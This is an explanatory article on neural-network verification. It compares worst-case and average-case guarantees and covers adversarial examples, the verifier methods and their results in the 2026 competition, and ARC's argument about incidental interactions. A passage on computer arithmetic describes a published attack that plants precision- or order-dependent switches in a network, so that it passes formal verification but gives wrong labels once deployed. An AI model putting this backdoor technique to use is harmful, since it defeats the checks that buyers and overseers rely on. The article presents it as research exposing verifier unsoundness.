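# Worst-case verification and average-case guarantees for neural networks: the problem of incidental interactions

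## What do worst-case and average-case guarantees each promise?

A guarantee about a neural network covers its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. A worst-case guarantee holds for every case in a stated set, however unlikely. An average-case guarantee is a claim about an expected value or a frequency under a stated probability distribution. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a precise specification, has mostly aimed at worst-case guarantees. This is difficult for large networks because a proof has to allow for every way the network's parts could affect one another, including incidental interactions, which are effects that play no role in the behaviour being studied. These allowances add up until the proved limits are too loose to be useful. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has been developing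 an alternative that estimates average behaviour from the network's internals without requiring a proof.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output of that function is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common function that keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2·3 − 4 = 2. It turns the inputs 1 and 4 into zero, because the sum is −2.

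Training sets a network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The usual check afterwards is a test score, which is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

### Why a high test score was not enough

A network's test score is weak evidence of how it will handle inputs chosen to make it fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but the network now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An input that has been slightly altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

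The photograph was not an isolated case. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one type of network misclassified only 0.94% of the ordinary test images. The same type of network misclassified 89.4% when Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, although people could still read the digits easily.

In their explanation, a neuron computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of typical size m, and an attacker may move each pixel by at most ε. The attacker moves every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, so the effects add up and the sum shifts by εmn. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by only about εm√n. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784 and √n = 28, so the attacker's shift is 28 times as large as the typical random one. Training on randomly perturbed digits accordingly did almost nothing,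 and the error rate under attack was still at least 86.2%. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

More than a decade of work has narrowed the gap without closing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 defended models on a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust of them correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of images under a standard set of attacks. The best undefended model correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered images. The 75.28% is not a guarantee, because it measures accuracy only against known attacks, and stronger attacks have defeated many earlier defences, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) notes. Much of the work on formal guarantees for networks began against this background of defeated defences, according to *Critically Assessing the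 State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024).

### The two claims side by side

Let f(x) be a score for the network's behaviour on input x: 1 if the behaviour is acceptable, 0 if it is not. The two kinds of guarantee then read:

- Worst case: for every input x in a set S, f(x) = 1.
- Average case: the expected value of f(x), when x comes from a distribution D, is at least b.

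*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a standard worst-case example from aviation. A network takes five measurements of the position and speed of two aircraft and outputs one of five pieces of advice to the pilot. One of its specifications requires that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, so S is the set of all measurements that fit this description. Another common specification, local robustness, requires that every image within a small distance ε of a given image produce nearly the same output, which rules out adversarial examples within that distance.

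An example of an average-case claim comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Here D makes all sequences of four such numbers equally likely, and f(x) is 1 when the network's answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of f(x) is the network's accuracy. The average accuracy across 151 such networks was 0.9992.

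The average-case claim holds only for D and does not identify which inputs fail. The worst-case claim covers only inputs in S, and a good S is hard to specify. For images, S would ideally contain every picture the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues observe that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Verifiers use small regions around the training images instead.

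### Three choices that often run together

A guarantee involves three choices that can be made independently, although people tend to speak of "worst-case" and "average-case" methods as if each came with a fixed set of choices.

One is coverage, meaning whether the claim concerns every input or an average over inputs, with many possibilities in between. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) distinguishes between asking whether any adversarial example exists within distance γ of an input and asking what share of the perturbations within that distance change the label. Zhao ties the first question to security, where an attacker will search for a single bad case, and the second to safety in settings without an attacker, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. Training involves a similar choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*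 (2025) contrasts ordinary training, which produces accurate but brittle models, with training against the worst perturbation, which produces robust but overly conservative ones, and proposes robustness to most perturbations as a middle course.

Whatever a claim covers, its support may be a proof, statistical evidence or a heuristic estimate, which is a best guess that new information can overturn. Even a claim about every input can rest partly on statistics, as in randomized smoothing, the method of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). This method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the majority label. A theorem converts the size of the majority into a safe distance. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and 90% of all noisy copies get the same label, no shift of the image shorter than about 0.64 can change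 the majority label. But the 90% is estimated from a finite number of runs, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the experimenters set below 0.1%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also combine worst-case and average-case guarantees. Their certificate accounts for every perturbation of an image but limits errors only on average over images. In expectation, at most 5% of future inputs will pass the check even though an attack has flipped their label. In exchange, the method needs 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also certifies fewer images, 56% instead of 70%.

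The remaining choice is what to assume about the parts of the network that nobody has understood. When an analyst has worked out most of a network's computation, subtracting the understood part leaves an error term. The analyst can assume that this error does as much damage as it possibly could, or that it behaves typically. As with the 784 pixels, small errors that all push the same way add up in proportion to their number, while unrelated errors mostly cancel.

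An average-case guarantee can still have loose bounds, because its proof can rely on worst-case assumptions about parts of the network. Gross and colleagues, for example, prove claims about a network's average accuracy over all sequences. The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof has to leave some parts of the network unexplained, and Gross and colleagues set those parts to whatever values hurt accuracy most, a step they call "pessimal ablation".

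ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the problem to the notion of proof itself, which requires bounding every possible interaction. ARC's own estimates rely on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. Gross and colleagues name typical-case heuristic guarantees as one possible solution.

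| Method | Inputs covered | Support | Parts not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of local robustness | every input near a given one | proof | as harmful as possible |
| Short accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues | average over all sequences | proof | as harmful as possible |
| Randomized smoothing | every perturbation of a given image | statistical | not examined |
| Certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues | every perturbation, averaged over images | statistical | not examined |
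| Test score | average over the test distribution | statistical | not examined |
| Heuristic estimates of ARC | average over a stated distribution | best guess | typical, until someone points out structure |

### Sampling as the baseline

The easiest way to estimate an average is Monte Carlo sampling, which requires no understanding of the network. It draws N random inputs from D, runs the network on each and averages the scores. The expected squared error is the variance of f(x) divided by N, whatever the size or design of the network. Any other method has to compete with this, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* explicitly sets the standard that an estimate made from the weights should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing.

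Sampling is hard to improve on when failures are common. A network with an accuracy of 0.9992 on the four-number task fails on 0.08% of sequences. Testing it on ten thousand random sequences would estimate that rate to within about 0.03 percentage points, using less than a thousandth of the computation needed to run every sequence.

Tests can miss rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. So after N runs without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/N. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples larger than 30, with the warning that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless.

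Showing that failures are rare can take a great deal of testing. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/N rule gives the same figure. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in road conditions potentially invalidates the miles already driven. Further training, or a change in the inputs users send, can likewise invalidate earlier tests of a neural network.

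ARC gives an example of what knowledge of a network's internals could add. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analyst can tell from the network's structure that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately and multiplying takes about three million. If the conditions actually tend to occur together, the product can be too low by many orders of magnitude.

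Sampling also relies on the inference that untested inputs behave like tested ones, which ARC wants to avoid. This inference is sound for random draws from D, within the limits given by the 3/N rule. It does not protect against an attacker, who does not draw from D.

### From an average to every input

When the number of possible inputs is finite, a strong enough average-case guarantee is also a worst-case one. For example, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63. If all are equally likely, a single failing sequence gives a failure rate of one in 16,777,216, so proving that the rate is lower proves that no sequence fails. An accuracy of 0.9992 still leaves about 13,400 failing sequences. By the 3/N rule, supporting a rate below one in 16,777,216 by sampling would take about 50 million runs without a failure. That is three times as many runs as checking every sequence,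 and it would give only 95% confidence.

The same reasoning shows how much protection a weaker bound gives. Suppose a proof limits the failure rate under D to δ, and the input distribution then shifts so that no input is more than K times as likely as it was under D. The failure rate is then at most Kδ. If the shift is mild, K is small and a modest δ is enough. An attacker who submits the same sequence every time makes it 16,777,216 times as likely, so the bound is useful only if δ is below one in 16,777,216.

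For realistic inputs, the threshold can't be reached in practice. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Nobody can run a network on all of them, or on any meaningful fraction, so a proof about every such image has to cover whole regions of inputs at a time.

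## How do formal verifiers work, and how far do they scale?

Formal verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network meets a specification, most often local robustness. To state this specification exactly, let x* be an image that the network labels correctly, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any one of its pixel values. The set S then contains every image whose values all lie within ε of those of x*. If f_c(x) is the network's score for the correct label c, and f_i(x) its score for another label i, the network is locally robust at x* when

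f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every x in S and every label i other than c.

The difference on the left is the margin. A verifier has to show that the margin's smallest value over S is above zero without running the network on every image in S.

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for adversarial examples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, because no such examples exist when the property holds, but it is not sound. Formal verifiers are designed primarily for soundness, and differ mainly in how much completeness they give up for speed.

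### Exact search

A ReLU is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" when it outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network computes only weighted sums, so the margin is a linear function of the input. Linear programming, a standard technique for minimising linear functions under linear constraints, then quickly finds the smallest margin for that pattern. An exact verifier covers every on-off pattern that inputs in S can produce.

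For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x), and the margin 0.25 + b − a. If x is positive, both neurons are on and the margin is 0.25 + x; otherwise both are off and the margin is 0.25. The margin never drops below 0.25, so the network is robust.

Early exact verifiers handed this search to general-purpose solvers. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) look for a counterexample by fixing the state of one ReLU after another and backtracking whenever the constraints contradict each other. Mixed-integer programming instead gives each ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's sum z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output h has to satisfy

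h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and δ = 0 forces h = 0. The solver minimises the margin over the inputs and the δ's together.

If k ReLUs could each be on or off, they have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks described earlier have 300 ReLUs each, so each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, as Szász and colleagues note in their review of these methods, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

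This is because a network can encode 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(q − p − r) equals 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such neuron per clause, with a few more neurons to rule out in-between values such as 0.5. The sum is zero only when the inputs satisfy the formula, so a verifier that was fast on all networks could be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

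Verification is hard in the worst case, but many instances are easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition that includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Four of the competing verifiers decided all 100 correctly.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest sound method tracks a range of possible values for every neuron. Suppose a layer's inputs have ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r. If the layer has weights W and constants d, the ranges of its sums have

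midpoints c′ = Wc + d and half-widths r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then turns the range from c′ − r′ to c′ + r′ into the range from max(0, c′ − r′) to max(0, c′ + r′). Repeating this layer by layer takes only about twice the computation of running the network once, and ends with a range for the margin.

For each neuron in the first layer, the range is exact. An attacker can reach either end of it by moving every pixel with or against the sign of its weight, as in the explanation of adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues. In later layers the ranges can be too wide, because the rule combines the worst values of all the neurons even if no single input produces them all. In the tiny network, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, so the lower limit on the margin is 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75. This limit combines a = 1 with b = 0, but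 the only input that gives a = 1 also gives b = 2. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" even though the network is robust.

### Linear relaxations

Bounds become tighter if the verifier remembers how each neuron depends on the input. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two closely related methods, do this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. A ReLU that is on for all of S, or off for all of S, is already linear there and needs no approximation. For the others, with sums between a negative l and a positive u,

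αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

holds for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The method starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The result is a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin, and its minimum over S is easy to compute.

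In the tiny network, b ≥ 2αx and a ≤ (x + 1)/2, so the margin is at least

0.25 + 2αx − (x + 1)/2.

With α = 0, the smallest value of this expression is −0.75, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound improves to −0.25. The α-CROWN refinement searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. In this example, however, no pair of lines that bounds the neurons separately can improve on −0.25, so the answer is still "unknown".

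Another family of verifiers encloses the possible activations in a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions, each of which can be added to the centre with any coefficient from −1 to 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that weighted sums map one zonotope exactly to another. The verifier approximates only the ReLUs that could be either on or off, and it handles each of these neurons separately. The list of directions tends to grow from layer to layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) says that heuristics can keep the list short, which speeds up the analysis but makes the bounds less precise.

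### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine bounds that take little compute with exact search. They first compute a bound for all of S. If it is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, they pick a ReLU that could be either on or off, split the problem into one case for each state, and compute new bounds with the extra information. They keep splitting the unsettled cases until every case has a bound above zero, they find a counterexample, or they run out of time.

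The tiny network needs only one split, on a. If a is on, then x is at least 0, so b is also on and the margin is at least 0.25. If a is off, then b is also off and the margin is exactly 0.25. In general, a verifier that splits every ReLU reaches the same patterns as the previous method, so branch and bound is complete given unlimited time. It saves time when a bound settles a case early, because that rules out counterexamples in all the case's remaining patterns at once. The number of cases can still double with every split.

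α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, works this way and does most of the computation on graphics processors (GPUs). The β refers to a technique for feeding the splits back into the linear bounds. The program also adds constraints that exclude impossible combinations of ReLU states, and for smaller networks it can fall back on mixed-integer programming. Later extensions cover functions other than ReLUs, including those in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

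### What verifiers can prove in 2026

In the competition, an instance is one network with one specification and a time limit. The main track of the 2026 edition had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, up from 16 groups a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The average time limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across groups. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

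The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without an incorrect answer. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

The specifications cover much more than local robustness. Some require a network's predictions for a power grid to nearly satisfy the grid's physical constraints. Others require a neural controller to keep a simulated quadrotor stable, or an object detector to still find an object in a slightly altered picture. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the groups in Ladner and colleagues' report.

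| Networks | Parameters | What the specification requires | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | correct advice in stated situations | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same label throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | small violations of grid constraints | 10 minutes | 62 | 6 | 1 |
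| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | local robustness | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same label when chosen pixels change | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved on the older problems. When researchers first worked on the collision-avoidance networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 instances within the 116-second limit.

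The 94% depends on the mix of instances, so it does not estimate how often verification works in general. Nearly a third of the instances concern the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those instances, α,β-CROWN's share drops to 91%. Several groups, however, leave out easy cases. The CIFAR-100 group, for example, excludes every image that plain CROWN can verify.

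A very simple entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of what the more elaborate methods add. It searches for adversarial examples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It refuted 1,007 instances, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which explains part of the difference.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG-16 specifications allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The transformers are harder because they multiply activations by one another and apply functions that need looser approximations than a ReLU. Image generators in another group have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their input values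 vary.

Many of the certified sets are also very small. For one group of networks that recognise objects in indoor scenes, the specifications require the label to stay the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

### Transformers and language models

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs for interval propagation and CROWN must hold all the weights and relaxation coefficients on a single GPU. They adapt techniques from large-model training to spread these matrices over several GPUs. This removes the memory limit but does not tighten the bounds.

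*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt to verify a language model. Zhang and colleagues studied the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than the largest current models. They knew of no earlier report of verifying a complete model of this size. GPT-2 represents each token, a word or part of a word, by 768 numbers called its embedding. They allowed each number to change by up to ε, for all tokens at once, and asked whether the most likely next token would stay the same.

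They tested 50 inputs at three values of ε, and also searched for changes that would alter the prediction.

| ε | Inputs certified | Inputs where the search found no change of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 0.001 | 46 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 0.002 | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The drop at ε = 0.002 comes mainly from a crude bound on the roughly 50,000 less likely tokens. When the comparison includes only the 20 most likely tokens, the method certifies 45 inputs.

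These certificates cover no text other than the original input, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the change needed to turn one token into another, according to Zhang and colleagues' calibration. The results show that the prediction is stable under small numerical disturbances, but not that it stays the same when a user rewords the prompt.

The certificates are also not strict proofs. Zhang and colleagues approximate the whole network by a linear function around the original input and add an allowance for the approximation error. They estimate this allowance from randomly perturbed inputs and double it for safety. A search of 150 combinations of input and ε found no wrong certificates, but such a search can miss counterexamples. A strict allowance can be computed, but it is far larger. In tests on a small four-layer transformer, the sampled allowance was at most 1.33% of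 the strict one. For the input to the last layer at ε = 0.01, the sampled allowance was 0.22 and the strict one was 249.

Zhang and colleagues prove a result about GPT-2's first layer without sampling. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. At ε = 0.001, they prove that the token a first-layer head attends to most stays the same in 70.2% of cases. An attack changed that token in 27.3% of cases, so the true share is at most 72.7% and the bound is nearly tight. In the second layer, where the method already relies on sampling, it certifies 47.9% of cases, against an upper limit of 78.1%. For the largest model they tried, with 355 million parameters, certifying a similar claim about the second layer took about 45 minutes per input and succeeded in 41.1% of cases.

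### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training does this by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. In the simplest version, the developer computes the lowest margin that interval propagation allows for each training image and adjusts the weights to raise it. This encourages weights that keep the ranges narrow, so fewer ReLUs could be either on or off. Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network heavily, so recent methods combine them with ordinary adversarial examples. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the loss on an adversarial example and the loss given by the interval bounds.

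Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
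| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified networks lose a lot of accuracy on unperturbed images. At ε = 8/255, they label only about 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The most robust model on the leaderboard that Bunzel reviewed labels 93.6% correctly but has no certificate.

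Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so slow verification can hide real improvements. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but its verification timed out on 14.33% of images. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, while the standard network's lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, so the figures don't settle which is more robust. According to the proposal for this benchmark, this makes complete verification a growing bottleneck for certified training. A better-trained network has little practical value if its guarantee can't be verified in reasonable time.

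### Errors in verifiers and in computer arithmetic

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT, another strong entry, gave 94. These counts include supposed counterexamples that failed when the organisers ran the network on them.

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because the organisers usually notice it only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better on this group, but the proposers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples, so the group is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers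 on other groups. Some groups now contain counterexamples, planted by the proposers, that standard attacks rarely find. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Even a bug-free verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network. Verifiers usually analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, whereas the 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. Verifiers that account for rounding in their own calculations guarantee only that their bounds contain the exact real-number result,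 so the deployed network's result can still fall outside them.

Szász and colleagues turned this gap into an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. Depending on the result, the network behaves normally or switches to wrong labels. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's behaviour depended on the order of addition. With the same library on the same type of processor, it labelled 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

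They then ran eight well-known verifiers, including an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, on the altered networks. All eight missed both the switch that depends on precision and the best-hidden of three switches that depend on the order of addition. That last switch did not go off in any of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried, but they argue that a verifier should still catch it because it is hard to know every order that a deployed system might use.

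The attack requires someone who can tamper with the weights, so a person who buys a network from an untrusted supplier could receive a correct proof of robustness for a network that misbehaves once it is installed. The attack does not show that networks from ordinary training contain such switches. In those networks, rounding matters mostly when the margin is close to zero. The competition's organisers have run into this milder problem with counterexamples that are valid on one system and narrowly fail on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses by less than 0.0001 still earns full points, although it does not overturn another verifier's proof.

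Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is sound for the deployed network if the order of additions is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is itself NP-hard. They do not offer a practically sound verifier.

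## Why must a proof cover every interaction inside a network?

Verifiers often return "unknown" for networks that are robust, because their bounds allow for combinations of activations that no input produces. Better verifiers rule out some of these combinations. But Jacob Hilton of ARC argued in 2024 that provable guarantees about complex behaviour are unrealistic for large networks, however well people understand them, "because the notion of proof is too strict".

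### Error terms

A proof contains an error term for each way the unexplained parts of a network can affect the result. An analyst cannot drop a term just because it looks unimportant. Without further knowledge, the analyst must bound each term by the largest value it could take, and these bounds add up even if most of the terms are incidental to the network's behaviour.

Errors also multiply across layers. Suppose each layer should pass a signal on unchanged, but the analyst knows this only to within 10%. The signal could be 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times its proper size after four layers, and 117 times after 50. If each layer is instead equally likely to be 10% too high or too low, and the layers are unrelated, the typical error after 50 layers is about 80%, which is still large but far below the worst case.

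ARC's example comes from image-recognition networks, in which some neurons respond to curved edges. An "early curve detector" in one layer connects to a "late curve detector" in the next through a five-by-five grid of weights. An interpretability researcher can look at these weights and conclude that the early neuron drives the late one. These weights alone don't prove it, because the late neuron also receives input from other neurons in the earlier layer, and one of them could be an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the early detector's effect. Researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone has pointed one out, but a proof has to rule it out.

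Suppose the early detector adds 10 to the late neuron's sum, and each of 400 other neurons adds or subtracts 0.1. If the 400 contributions are unrelated, they typically total about 0.1 × √400 = 2 in either direction, and the sum stays near 10. If all 400 are negative, they total −40 and the sum drops to −30. Many neurons with tiny effects can therefore cancel the detector's contribution together, even without an anti-detector.

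To replace the 40 with something close to 2, the analyst has to prove that the contributions do not reinforce each other. Average-case claims require this too, because the variance of a sum depends on the covariance of every pair of its terms, and 400 neurons form 79,800 pairs. Each covariance depends on what the earlier layers compute, so a proof about one connection between two neurons can require facts about most of the network.

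### A calculation with four layers

The simplest case of a lost relation is a neuron subtracted from its own copy. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. Interval propagation gives each copy the range from 0 to 1, so it gives the difference the range from −1 to 1. Both ranges are correct, but they omit the fact that the two copies depend on the same x.

Such losses compound over several layers. For example, suppose a network has 256 inputs and four layers of 256 neurons, with no ReLUs to keep the calculation simple. Each weight is 1/16 or −1/16, chosen at random. If each input may be off by at most ε, how far off can an output be?

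With interval propagation, each neuron adds up 256 errors of size ε, each multiplied by 1/16, so the error can grow by a factor of 256/16 = 16. After four such layers, the factor is 16⁴ = 65,536.

No input comes close to this bound. To shift one first-layer neuron by 16ε, an attacker has to match the signs of all 256 of that neuron's weights. The weights of the other 255 neurons have unrelated signs, so the same input typically shifts each of those neurons by only about ε. Interval propagation nevertheless computes the second layer's bounds as if all 256 neurons had shifted by 16ε, each in the most harmful direction.

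The true worst case comes from multiplying the four weight matrices before computing any bounds. Each entry of the product is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the entries again have a typical size of 1/16. Their average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times that. An attacker who knows all the weights can therefore shift an output by about 256 × 0.8/16 ≈ 13 times ε.

Independent errors have a much smaller effect. Their effect on an output grows with the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about √(256 × 1/256) = 1, so the errors keep their typical size.

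A verifier can get a bound between these figures by tracking the length of the vector of all 256 errors instead of a separate range for each. That length is initially at most √256 × ε = 16ε. A random matrix of this kind stretches a vector by at most a factor of about 2, which a computer can check for each matrix. After four layers, the length is therefore at most about 2⁴ × 16ε = 256ε, and no single output can be off by more than that length.

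| How the error is calculated | Growth over four layers |
|---|---|
| Intervals, layer by layer | 65,536 |
| Vector lengths, layer by layer | about 256 |
| Exact worst case, from the product of the matrices | about 13 |
| Typical size, if the input errors are independent | about 1 |

The gap between 65,536 and 1 has two causes. A factor of about 5,000 comes from ignoring how the layers combine. Multiplying the matrices removes this factor, and the result is still a proof. The remaining factor of 13 is how much larger the effect of the worst input is than that of a typical one. No proof of a worst-case claim can remove it, because the bad input exists. An average-case claim avoids it and is also easy to prove for this network, because the formula for the typical effect of input errors is exact if the stated distribution makes them independent.

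Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general rule for networks without ReLUs. If W₁ to W₄ are the weight matrices and |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W, the exact error limits come from |W₄W₃W₂W₁| and the interval limits from |W₄||W₃||W₂||W₁|. Taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. For networks with random initial weights, they prove that the ratio of the exact limit to the interval limit shrinks as a power of the width and exponentially with depth.

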